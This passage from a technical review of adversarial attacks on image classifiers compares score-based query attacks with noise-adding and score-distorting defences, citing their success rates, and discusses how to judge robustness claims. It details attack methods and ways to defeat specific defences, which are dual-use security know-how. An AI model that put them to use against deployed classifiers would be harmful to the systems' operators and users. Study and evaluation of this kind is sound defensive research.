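4. Subtract the average loss from each loss and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a z-score.
5. Move the mean towards vectors with low losses and away from those with high ones, in proportion to their z-scores.

If four samples have losses of 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.6, their z-scores are about −0.3, 0.3, 1.4 and −1.4. The update moves the mean most strongly toward the fourth vector and equally strongly away from the third.

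NAttack uses the same update as natural evolution strategies, so it does estimate a gradient. This is the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the mean of the distribution, not of the loss at a single image. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the attack less sensitive to sudden jumps in the classifier's output. It also suits randomized classifiers, because each of the 300 queries has its own draw of the classifier's randomness. One update therefore averages over 300 perturbations and 300 draws.

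The limit was 600 iterations, or 180,000 queries per image, though Li and colleagues adjusted the sample size and learning rate for images where these settings failed. The table compares NAttack's success rates with those of Ilyas and colleagues' NES attack and a white-box attack using BPDA.

| Defence | Dataset and limit | NAttack | NES | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 100% | 96.2% | 100% |
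| Random Self-Ensemble | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 100% | – | – |
| Adv-BNN | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.035 | 75.3% | – | 48.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 0.031 | 96.5% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Pixel deflection | ImageNet, ε = 0.015 | 100% | 8.5% | 97.0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 limit | 100% | 66.5% | 100% |

Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Adv-BNN combines adversarial training with random network weights, and Li and colleagues attacked an ensemble of ten such networks. Each query therefore used ten networks, which averaged away some of the noise.

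The comparison with NES shows that randomness can greatly weaken one score-based attack while barely hindering another. NES succeeded on every image against the undefended ImageNet network, but on only 45.9% with random resizing and padding. Li and colleagues tested possible reasons for the difference by modifying NES and running it against stochastic activation pruning. Its success rate rose from 96.2% to 97.7% when they treated the size limit as part of the evaluation, to 98.9% when they added the tanh transformation, and to 100% when they added z-scores. These gains are small because NES was already effective against that defence, so they can't explain its much larger failures on ImageNet.

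Noise still slowed the attack. NAttack eventually fooled both the pruned network and an undefended one on every CIFAR-10 image, but its success rate rose much more slowly against the pruned one. Li and colleagues note that pruning would therefore have an advantage if queries were limited. The z-scores may partly explain the slowdown. If the true losses of the 300 samples have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the draws add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by the combined standard deviation shrinks the useful part of the update to about a fifth of its size without noise.

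White-box attacks matched or beat NAttack on several of these defences. Against random resizing and padding, BPDA succeeded on every image and took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 71 seconds for NAttack. NAttack did better only on Adv-BNN and, by a small amount, pixel deflection. As with earlier cases in which a score-based attack beat a gradient attack, the gradient attack on Adv-BNN may have been too weak.

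NAttack's success rates are not comparable with GenAttack's 70%, because NAttack is untargeted and samples from its final distribution until the classifier gives a wrong label. When the classifier is randomized, that label can result from a lucky draw. Requiring three wrong labels in a row, or estimating p on fresh draws, could lower the reported rates, especially for defences that often misclassify clean images.

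### Newer tests

Both experiments are several years old, and most of the defences in them had already failed against white-box attacks. In the more recent *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Square Attack lowered a randomized classifier's accuracy by only about half as much as gradient attacks with EOT. Standard Square Attack neither averages repeated scores nor rescores its best image, so the elite trap may account for some of the difference. Rerunning it with averaging and a rescored elite, at the same total number of evaluations, would show how much of the remaining accuracy is due to the defence and how much to a search not designed for noise.

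## Defences that add noise against query-based attacks

Pixel dropping and activation pruning hamper a search only as a side effect, but other defences deliberately alter the classifier's answers to mislead an attacker who compares candidates. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* explained in 2021 that query-based attacks assume each output corresponds exactly to the input sent, and that a little added noise breaks this assumption for both gradient estimation and local search. These defences are the strongest evidence that gradient-free search does not always overcome randomness.

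| Defence | Where it acts | Random? | Always keeps the predicted label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense | Input | Yes | No |
| Randomized feature defence | Hidden layers | Yes | No |
| Dashed Line Defense | Output scores | No | Yes |
| Random Logit Scaling | Output scores | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | Output scores | No | Yes |

All five are meant for attackers who can query the classifier but can't compute its gradients.

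### Noise on each query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every pixel value of every query. The attacker compares the score at the current image x with the score at x + a·u, where u is a random direction and a is the size of the step. If the score is roughly linear near x and u is also Gaussian, the noise reverses the comparison with probability

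e = (1/π)·arctan(√2·ν/a).

The factor √2 appears because both queries are noisy. The slope of the score cancels out, so the error rate e depends only on the ratio ν/a. It is 4.5% when the noise is a tenth of the step, 30% when the two are equal and 48% when the noise is ten times the step, and it never exceeds the 50% expected from random guessing.

Qin and colleagues' theory also depends on this ratio. For attacks that estimate gradients, their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/a + 0.71)². Noise equal to the step raises the bound about sixfold, and noise ten times the step raises it about 230 times. However, an upper bound can't prove that an attack needs many queries. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) make this objection in *Dashed Line Defense* and note that the argument needed lower bounds.

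The experiments are better evidence that the ratio of noise to step size matters. On CIFAR-10, noise of ν = 0.01 rarely stopped an NES attack with steps of the same size, but it stopped more attacks as the steps became smaller. An attacker who knows about the noise can therefore take larger steps, but these give a poorer estimate of the local slope. On ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8% when the step grew from 0.01 to 0.05.

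The defender can't freely raise the noise level ν either, because noise lowers accuracy on clean images. At ν = 0.02, clean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% for a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9% to 73.0% for an ImageNet network. Fine-tuning on noisy images allowed Qin and colleagues to use ν = 0.05, with clean accuracies of 92.4% and 71.2%.

They also tested attackers who repeat each query and average the scores. The table shows success rates at ν = 0.02 and a perturbation size of 0.05. The total is fixed at 10,000 queries, so more repeats leave fewer candidates.

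| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1 / 5 / 10 repeats | ImageNet: 1 / 5 / 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 69.9% / 83.8% / 87.9% | 64.7% / 80.0% / 82.9% |
| SignHunter | 63.3% / 77.6% / 80.9% | 46.8% / 54.4% / 56.9% |
| NES | 51.6% / 54.8% / 55.7% | 23.8% / 22.5% / 21.9% |
| Greedy block search | 28.0% / 23.9% / 20.7% | 33.4% / 32.2% / 30.8% |

Repeating each query helped Square Attack and SignHunter on both datasets, but made greedy block search worse. With ten repeats, greedy block search needs 1,920 queries for its first pass over the 192 coarse blocks. NES used steps of only 0.001, a twentieth the size of the noise, so its results are weak evidence of how well a tuned version could do.

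When Qin and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of repeats for each attack, the noise alone gave little protection against the strongest attacks. Square Attack succeeded on 88.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 89.9% of ImageNet images. Even with tuning, greedy block search succeeded on only 31.2% and 46.0%, so success against this defence depends heavily on the search method. These rates may be somewhat too high, because an attack counted as successful once the margin was negative, and the noise can produce a wrong label by chance.

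Noise was more useful when combined with adversarial training. Square Attack succeeded on 50.1% of CIFAR-10 images against an adversarially trained network and on 27.0% when the defence also added noise at ν = 0.05. The combination had a clean accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 89.5% for adversarial training alone.

### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, move the noise from the input to one or more hidden layers. Their analysis adds one factor to the error formula:

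e = (1/π)·arctan(√2·(ν/a)·G),

where G is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the hidden layer's values, divided by its length with respect to the input. If a layer has G = 3, noise equal to the step reverses 43% of comparisons, compared with 30% for the same noise at the input. Nguyen and colleagues also found that G tended to rise after a gradient step towards a wrong label, so the noise should mislead the attacker more as the attack progresses.

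A layer with a large G can still be a poor choice, because the same noise also disturbs clean images. The classifier mislabels a clean image when the noise's effect on the score exceeds the image's margin. The best layer is therefore one where the images most sensitive to noise also have large margins. In VGG19, adding noise at deeper layers gave a better trade-off than adding it to the input.

To compare the defences fairly, Nguyen and colleagues chose noise levels that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount for each. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after Square Attack with 10,000 queries, at noise levels that reduced clean accuracy by roughly two points.

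| Network | No defence | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ViT | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| DeiT | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

Moving the noise from the input to the network's features added only two to four points of accuracy. The choice of network mattered far more. The transformers ViT and DeiT kept most of their accuracy with either kind of noise. Feature noise had a much larger advantage for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 58.4% with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise.

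Repeating queries removed much of that protection against Square Attack. With ten repeats per candidate and the same total of 10,000 queries, the attack left VGG19 with 23.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under feature noise, compared with 58.4% without repeats. Under input noise, accuracy fell from 27.1% to 3.2%. NES did worse with repeats, leaving 86.0% accuracy under feature noise instead of 77.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues separately tested larger steps, with 1,000 queries. Raising Square Attack's starting square size from 0.05 to 0.3 lowered the accuracy of VGG19 with feature noise from 61.0% to 54.9%, and that of ViT from 63.9% to 51.9%. An intermediate size of 0.1 made the attack weaker than the default, so larger steps don't always help. Accuracy fell most under SignHunter, but SignHunter's step equals the allowed perturbation size, ε, so raising the step also raised ε. That result therefore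 doesn't show how well the defence holds at a fixed ε.

### Dashed Line Defense

Repeated queries are useless against a distortion that is the same every time. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, uses this fact. Its linear version replaces the true margin L with

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where τ is a constant and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, true margins of 2 and 3 appear as 4 and 3. An attacker who tries to lower the margin therefore raises it, until the search gets stuck. Reversing the direction of the search defeats this version. A second version, AAA-sine, makes the observed margin rise and fall in waves, so that neither direction works throughout.

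Two groups broke AAA-sine in 2026 with almost the same method, switching between lowering and raising the observed margin whenever progress stalls. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) calls its version the Pendulum attack. Adding it to Square Attack raised the success rate against a CIFAR-10 network with AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, and the average number of queries per success from 115 to 2,946.

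Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, to withstand this kind of switching. It is deterministic, and it changes only the highest score, never the order of the labels. The defence divides the true margin L into intervals of length τ. If b is the start of the interval that contains L, the attacker sees one of two values:

- upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)
- lower branch: b + hτ − h(L − b)

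A smaller true margin looks smaller on the upper branch but larger on the lower one. The defence alternates between the branches in narrow bands, so a slight change in L can move the result from one branch to the other.

With the settings Fu and colleagues tested, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a candidate with a true margin of 4.0 falls on the lower branch and appears to have a margin of 0.6. The search then rejects a better candidate, with a true margin of 3.0, because it falls on the upper branch and appears to have a margin of 3.9. It accepts a worse candidate, with a true margin of 4.5, because that margin appears as 0.45. Once a search reaches the lower branch, every better candidate in the same interval looks worse.

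Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a random version that uses the upper branch with probability p. Suppose that the true margin starts at τ or more, that no step changes it by as much as c, and that the attacker always keeps the lower observed margin. The attack then succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋,

even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6, c = 0.5 and p = 0.5, this is about 0.05%. With c = 3 it is only 50%, so the bound says little about attacks that take large steps, and it doesn't cover attackers who sometimes accept a worse score.

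The random version has a weakness that the proof doesn't cover. An attacker who repeats a query will see both values after three queries on average when p = 0.5, and can then track the upper one, which falls whenever the true margin does. (The paper's appendix gives five, but its formula counts two queries too many.) Because of this weakness, Fu and colleagues recommend the deterministic version.

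They tested it on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using Square Attack with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Besides the standard attack, they tried three modified rules for accepting candidates. One switches direction when progress stalls. Another accepts worse candidates half of the time. The third, simulated annealing, accepts worse candidates often at first and less often later. The success rates for a WideResNet-50 network were:

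| Attack rule | No defence | Random noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4% | 46.7% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 27.7% |
| Switch direction | 94.1% | 44.3% | 63.2% | 77.8% | 28.1% |
| Accept half of worse candidates | 63.6% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Simulated annealing | 41.9% | 43.8% | 44.1% | 38.1% | 39.1% |

Direction switching defeated AAA but had almost no effect on Dashed Line Defense. The defended network's clean accuracy was unchanged, while random noise caused errors on 4.2% of the images before any attack.

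Simulated annealing was the most successful of the four rules against Dashed Line Defense, but it is a weak attack. Without a defence, it fooled the network on only 41.9% of images, compared with 98.4% for the standard rule. The defence lowered annealing's success rate by less than three points on this network, and from 38.5% to 33.7% and from 22.0% to 18.6% on two others. Fu and colleagues describe the annealing result as an equilibrium between the best attack and the best defence, but this is true only among the rules they tried, which are all general-purpose and do not exploit the particular shape of the distortion. The remaining 60.9% accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the network's robustness, which may be much lower.

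### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the failure of AAA. They argue that its fixed pattern made it exploitable, and that a defence should be random. Random Logit Scaling, published in July 2026, multiplies all the network's raw scores (logits) by the same random number m before converting them to probabilities. If two labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the ratio between them becomes

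(p₁/p₂)^m.

Since m is always positive, the order of the labels stays the same and clean accuracy can't fall.

Suppose an image has two possible labels with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so its true margin is 0.20. The margin appears as 0.10 when m = 0.5 and as 0.77 when m = 5. A better candidate has a true margin of 0.10, which appears as 0.46 when m = 5. If m happens to be 0.5 for the first image and 5 for the candidate, the search rejects the improvement.

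Dashtbani and colleagues drew m uniformly between 0.5 and either 10 or 1,000. With the wider range, m is above 10 in 99% of draws. The image with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would then nearly always appear to have a top probability above 98%. A score-based attacker therefore learns little more than the label, which is close to having only decision-based access.

The main tests used ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates for the wider range of m. ZO-signSGD, like bandits and NES, estimates gradients.

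| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: before → after | ImageNet, ResNet-50: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% → 43.1% | 100% → 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% → 17.9% | 100% → 21.4% |
| Bandits | 100% → 1.6% | 99.6% → 27.5% |
| NES | 99.5% → 73.0% | 99.3% → 56.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% → 65.4% | 79.2% → 48.5% |

Square Attack's successful attacks on ImageNet averaged 14 queries with the defence and 74 without it. This suggests that it succeeded mainly on images where its starting stripes or first few squares were enough to fool the classifier, and that further searching achieved little. At ε = 0.1, where random patterns are more effective, its success rates were 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on ImageNet.

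The results also depend on the sample of images. In another experiment with the same CIFAR-10 network, attack and budget, but with all 10,000 test images instead of 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 53.0%.

Averaging over repeats was much more damaging. These are Square Attack's success rates on CIFAR-10, with random input noise for comparison:

| Repeats per candidate | Scaling, m up to 10 | Scaling, m up to 1,000 | Input noise, ν = 0.02 |
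|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 41.2% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% | 74.2% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% | 94.9% |
| 50 | 72.2% | 70.1% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% | 84.9% |

The first three rows allow 1,000 candidates each, so the total rises from 1,000 to 10,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues state a budget of 10,000 queries for all their evaluations, which would allow 400 candidates at 25 repeats and 100 at 100 repeats. The jump from 42.5% to 75.7% is surprisingly large for a change in repeats alone. The two halves of the table use different image samples, and other settings may also have differed.

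Even so, the lower rows undermine one of the paper's arguments. Without repeats, doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased Square Attack's success rate by only about two percentage points. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence makes the classifier robust and doesn't just delay the attack. But an attack that doesn't average may be stuck, in which case more queries won't help it. With averaging, about a quarter of the images remained robust.

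The defence also makes the classifier's confidence less reliable. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with m up to 10 and to 4.5% with m up to 1,000. This matters for users who act on the scores, for example by sending uncertain medical images to a doctor.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) returns to deterministic distortion, on the grounds that attackers can average out random noise. For each query, the defence computes the network's gradients and uses them to choose misleading scores.

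Let f be the true gap between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the gap that the attacker sees. The defence looks for output probabilities that make

∇f · ∇f̃

as small as possible, with a limit of 0.5 on the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. If the true gradient is (1, 2) and the attacker sees (1, −1), the product is −1. A step against the visible gradient then raises the true gap instead of lowering it.

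The defence cannot compute an exact solution because the visible gradient depends on the probabilities it is trying to choose. It therefore assumes that the distorted scores respond to the input in nearly the same way as the true ones. To save time on ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. If the highest probability ends up on the wrong label, a final correction restores the original prediction. The defence adds about 15% to the time per query.

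For very small Gaussian steps, the chance that the attacker misjudges a candidate is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the true and visible gradients, so an angle of 27° gives an error rate of 15%. The angles measured on ten ImageNet images during Square Attack ranged from about 25° to 84°, and the average on ten CIFAR-10 images was between 25° and 28°. All these angles are below 90°, so a small step against the visible gradient would still lower the true gap. The angles alone don't explain why the defence stops so many attacks. Part of the reason may be that Square Attack takes much larger steps than the theory assumes.

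The tests allowed only 1,000 queries per image. At ε = 0.05, Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet transformer, ViT-B/16. On the CIFAR-10 network, SignHunter fell from 99.0% to 14.5% and the bandits attack from 98.0% to 28.1%. Clean accuracy did not change. AAA did better against Square Attack on the transformer, reducing the attack's success rate to 26.7%.

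This defence changed the scores more than the others in the comparison did. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.11 for input noise. The average exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

The tests with informed attackers are weak because both modified attacks did worse than the standard one. On the transformer, the standard Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 24.0% for the version with ten repeats per candidate and 30.1% for the Pendulum version. The paper still takes 30.1% as the worst case. The repeats predictably weakened the attack, since they waste nine of every ten queries against a deterministic defence. The Pendulum attack was designed for the waves of AAA-sine.

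With the standard attack included, the worst case for Gradient Confusion Defense is 33.8%, compared with 40.5% for AAA and at least 36.2% for Random Logit Scaling. The lead over Random Logit Scaling is small and comes from a test with only 1,000 queries, enough for just 100 candidates at ten repeats each. These experiments don't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed for it or one with a larger query budget.

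### Attacks that do not use scores

A defence that changes the scores but never the label has no effect on a decision-based attack. Fu and colleagues state that Dashed Line Defense neither helps nor harms against such attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that Random Logit Scaling is ineffective against them. The same follows for Gradient Confusion Defense.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with AAA, which also keeps the label, support this. Against SignFlip, a decision-based attack that flips random signs in the perturbation, a CIFAR-10 VGG19 network kept 6.4% accuracy without a defence and 5.7% with AAA. It kept 86.0% with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise. Noise helps because decision-based attacks search for the boundary between two labels, where a small disturbance can change the label returned. The experiments with repeated queries covered only score-based attacks,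 so they don't show how much of this protection would remain if an attacker averaged over labels.

Dashtbani and colleagues consider decision-based attacks a smaller threat because they usually need many more queries. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that one of them, RayS, was more effective than the score-based attacks they tested, with and without defences. An evaluator who tests a score-distorting defence only with score-based attacks could therefore miss an easier way to fool the classifier.

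Transferred perturbations avoid noisy comparisons because the attacker searches on a substitute model. Qin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both leave these attacks to future work. With the three defences that preserve the label, a perturbation that fools the original network also fools the defended one, because both return the same label. Small input or feature noise should also make little difference on average, since Nguyen and colleagues assume that it leaves the mean output unchanged. It could still change the label in individual draws when the perturbed image is close to the decision boundary.

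Dashed Line Defense, Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion Defense do not change the underlying network or its labels, so an evaluator with white-box access can attack that network with FGSM or PGD just as well as without the defence. Replacing FGSM with a score-based search would make the classifier look far more robust than it is.

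## Judging a robustness claim

Suppose a search fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and fails on the other 60. The failures show only that this search found no adversarial examples for those images at this perturbation size and budget, so robust accuracy on this sample could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

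*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) defines a defence's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its robustness measured with that attack and its true robustness. Evaluators usually can't compute this gap, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If one attack leaves 75% accuracy and another leaves 10%, the defence's obscurity to the first is at least 65 percentage points.

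### Symptoms of misleading gradients

Athalye and colleagues list several results that a well-run gradient attack should not produce. One is a gradient-free search that outperforms a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a score-based attacker can, and more, so this result means the white-box attack is too weak.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.7% accuracy under a version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, barely below its 81.3% on clean images. Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 48.0%. The network's raw scores were so large that the loss gradient that PGD follows rounded to zero at almost every pixel. With raw scores of 1,200, 900 and 600, for example, the second label has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which single-precision arithmetic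 stores as zero.

Their remedy was a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example this ratio is 300/600, and it stays the same if all the scores shrink a hundredfold. With a targeted version of this loss, the gradient attack left 41.2% accuracy, less than Square Attack left, which showed that the gradients had been usable all along.

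Even after repairs, gradient attacks can remain weaker than gradient-free ones. On another network in the same study, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.3%. The network's designers had reported 52.4%. An evaluator who had run only gradient attacks would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 11.9 percentage points.

A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is also suspicious. PGD takes many steps along the gradient of the loss and FGSM takes only one, so PGD should do at least as well. If it does worse, it is probably stuck at a poor local maximum or using the wrong step size. With a randomized classifier, the evaluator should also check that both attacks averaged over enough draws of the defence's randomness.

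A third test, suggested by Athalye and colleagues, is to try 100,000 or more random points within the allowed perturbation size. If one of them fools the classifier where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example that was easy to find. *Keep It Real* reports a related failure, in which a BPDA attack on a diffusion purification defence left the classifier 69% accurate on 100 images at ε = 8/255. Random noise did about the same, so the approximate gradient carried no usable signal.

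The success rate should never fall as ε grows, and it should eventually reach 100%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages, raised ε as far as 128/255, and two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. With ε that large, an attacker can turn every page grey, so a fully effective attack should leave accuracy no better than guessing. The attack may therefore have been too weak, although the check used only ten pages.

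Randomness makes all these symptoms harder to interpret. A search that stops at the first wrong label can seem to beat PGD because of a lucky draw, so the evaluator should retest both attacks' final perturbations on fresh random draws of the defence before comparing them. It is easier to overlook that noise also hampers gradient-free search. A search may fail to beat PGD for that reason, so its failure is poor evidence that the gradients are good.

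### Early re-evaluations with SPSA

Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992, to check whether published defences were hiding adversarial perturbations. They call it gradient-free because it needs only the classifier's outputs, but in this report's terms it is gradient estimation. It resembles NES, but its trial steps move each pixel value up or down by the same amount, whereas NES draws its steps from a Gaussian distribution.

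The table shows each defence's accuracy under Uesato and colleagues' reproduction of the earlier type of attack and under their own attack. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable pixel values. The guided denoiser is a neural network that removes noise from the image.

| Defence | Dataset and ε | Earlier attack | New attack | Method of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
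| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole defence |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradient steps with fresh draws |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

SPSA succeeded against defences whose gradient was missing, such as JPEG compression, or vanished over a long computation, such as PixelDefend. Ordinary gradient attacks broke the only defence in the table that relied on test-time randomness. The study is therefore good evidence for using output-based attacks on non-differentiable defences, but it doesn't show that random defences require them.

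The cross-check in the last row found no problem. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD on the adversarially trained network and succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar check, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks also reached similar losses on most images. Image-by-image agreement is stronger evidence than similar averages, because two attacks with the same success rate may fool different images.

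### AutoAttack and randomized classifiers

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune attacks by hand. Its standard version runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD-T, the same method with the targeted DLR loss
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
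- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

APGD sets its own step size. It starts at 2ε and halves the step at preset checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

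For randomized models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step. They also changed Square Attack to accept a proposal only if it lowered the average loss over 20 evaluations, and reduced the number of proposals to 1,000. They left out FAB because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a small change in the classifier can make them fail.

The paper reports results for the averaged Square Attack on only one model, an ensemble of five networks with 82.4% clean accuracy. Using up to 20,000 evaluations per image, the attack lowered accuracy by less than four points, to 78.6%. APGD-CE lowered it to 48.8%.

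The combined AutoAttack result for that ensemble was 45.6%. For each image, Croce and Hein used the attack that did better on average over five runs. If an evaluator uses the same runs to choose the attack and to score it, luck inflates the success rate. For example, suppose two perturbations each fool the classifier with probability 0.5. If the evaluator tested each on five draws and kept the higher success rate, that rate would average 0.62. Scoring the chosen perturbation on new draws removes this bias.

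The released software has a separate "rand" version for randomized defences. Nie and colleagues describe it as containing only APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, with 20 draws per gradient by default. It omits Square Attack, so an evaluator who wants a gradient-free cross-check has to run one separately. These settings are probably still current, because an ecosyste.ms listing last synchronised in September 2025 dates the latest code change to May 2024.

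AutoAttack also evaluates a perturbation only once to determine whether it works, a problem that Liu, Liu and colleagues point out in *AutoAttackFix*, their modified version of the software. Suppose the first attack finds a perturbation with a fooling probability of 0.1, and the classifier happens to mislabel the image when AutoAttack checks it. AutoAttack records a success and skips the remaining attacks on that image, although one of them might have reached 0.8. The recorded success rate is then too high, but if the evaluator retests the stored perturbation on fresh random draws, it works only 10% of the time and the defence looks more robust than it is. The GitHub user LYMDLUT (2024) proposed evaluating each candidate several times and keeping the one that works most reliably.

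### Diffusion purification from 2022 to 2026

DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' diffusion purification defence, shows how much evaluation choices matter. Its first evaluation was more careful than most. It used gradients through the whole defence, averaged them over 20 draws, ran both versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower accuracy. On 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy, 5.4 points more than the best comparable adversarially trained network. Under a BPDA attack, it kept 81.4%.

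BPDA does poorly against diffusion purifiers because it treats the purifier as if it left the image almost unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this is roughly true of JPEG compression and simple blurring, but that diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images.

The main weakness of the 2022 evaluation by Nie and colleagues was how it computed the gradient. Ordinary backpropagation stores the result of every denoising step, which takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method. This method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only constant memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

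*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computes gradients through a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise as the defence in fewer, larger steps, so that backpropagation fits in memory. These gradients are only approximate, but they made PGD far more effective, lowering accuracy from 74.4% with adjoint gradients to 46.8%.

*ADBM* (2024) removed the approximation by storing some intermediate results and recomputing the others. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.8%, compared with 51.1% under Lee and Kim's method and 71.3% in the original evaluation. The last two figures differ from the ones above, apparently because *ADBM* used the larger of Nie and colleagues' two networks.

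| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Adjoint | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, apparently larger network | PGD with EOT | Full | 45.8% |

Better gradients lowered the robustness estimate only when the attack could use them. With the same surrogate gradients, accuracy was almost 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. AutoAttack's reliance on single evaluations may explain part of this gap. *DiffAttack* (2023) also attributes the failure of automatic attacks on purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. In the tests of *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*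 (2024), adversarial training looked better under PGD with EOT, and purification looked better under AutoAttack. A fair comparison uses each defence's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

The number of draws per attack step also affects the measured accuracy. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with 20 PGD steps and found 69.0% accuracy with one draw per step and 56.0% with ten. Both figures are well above Lee and Kim's 46.8%, perhaps because Lee and Kim ran their attack for 200 steps.

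Liu and colleagues also measured how much of a similar purifier's robustness comes from its randomness. The purifier kept 47.3% accuracy under the usual white-box attack, but only 16.8% when the attacker knew the random numbers it would use. Knowing only the noise added at the start barely helped the attacker, while knowing only the noise used during denoising lowered accuracy to 35.3%. An ordinary attacker can't know these numbers in advance, so 47.3% is the relevant figure for a normal deployment, provided the defender keeps the random seed secret.

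No later correction has restored the original claim. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still cites 46.84% and 45.83% as the results of the two main re-evaluations. These figures probably come from different networks, so their closeness may not mean that the re-evaluations agree.

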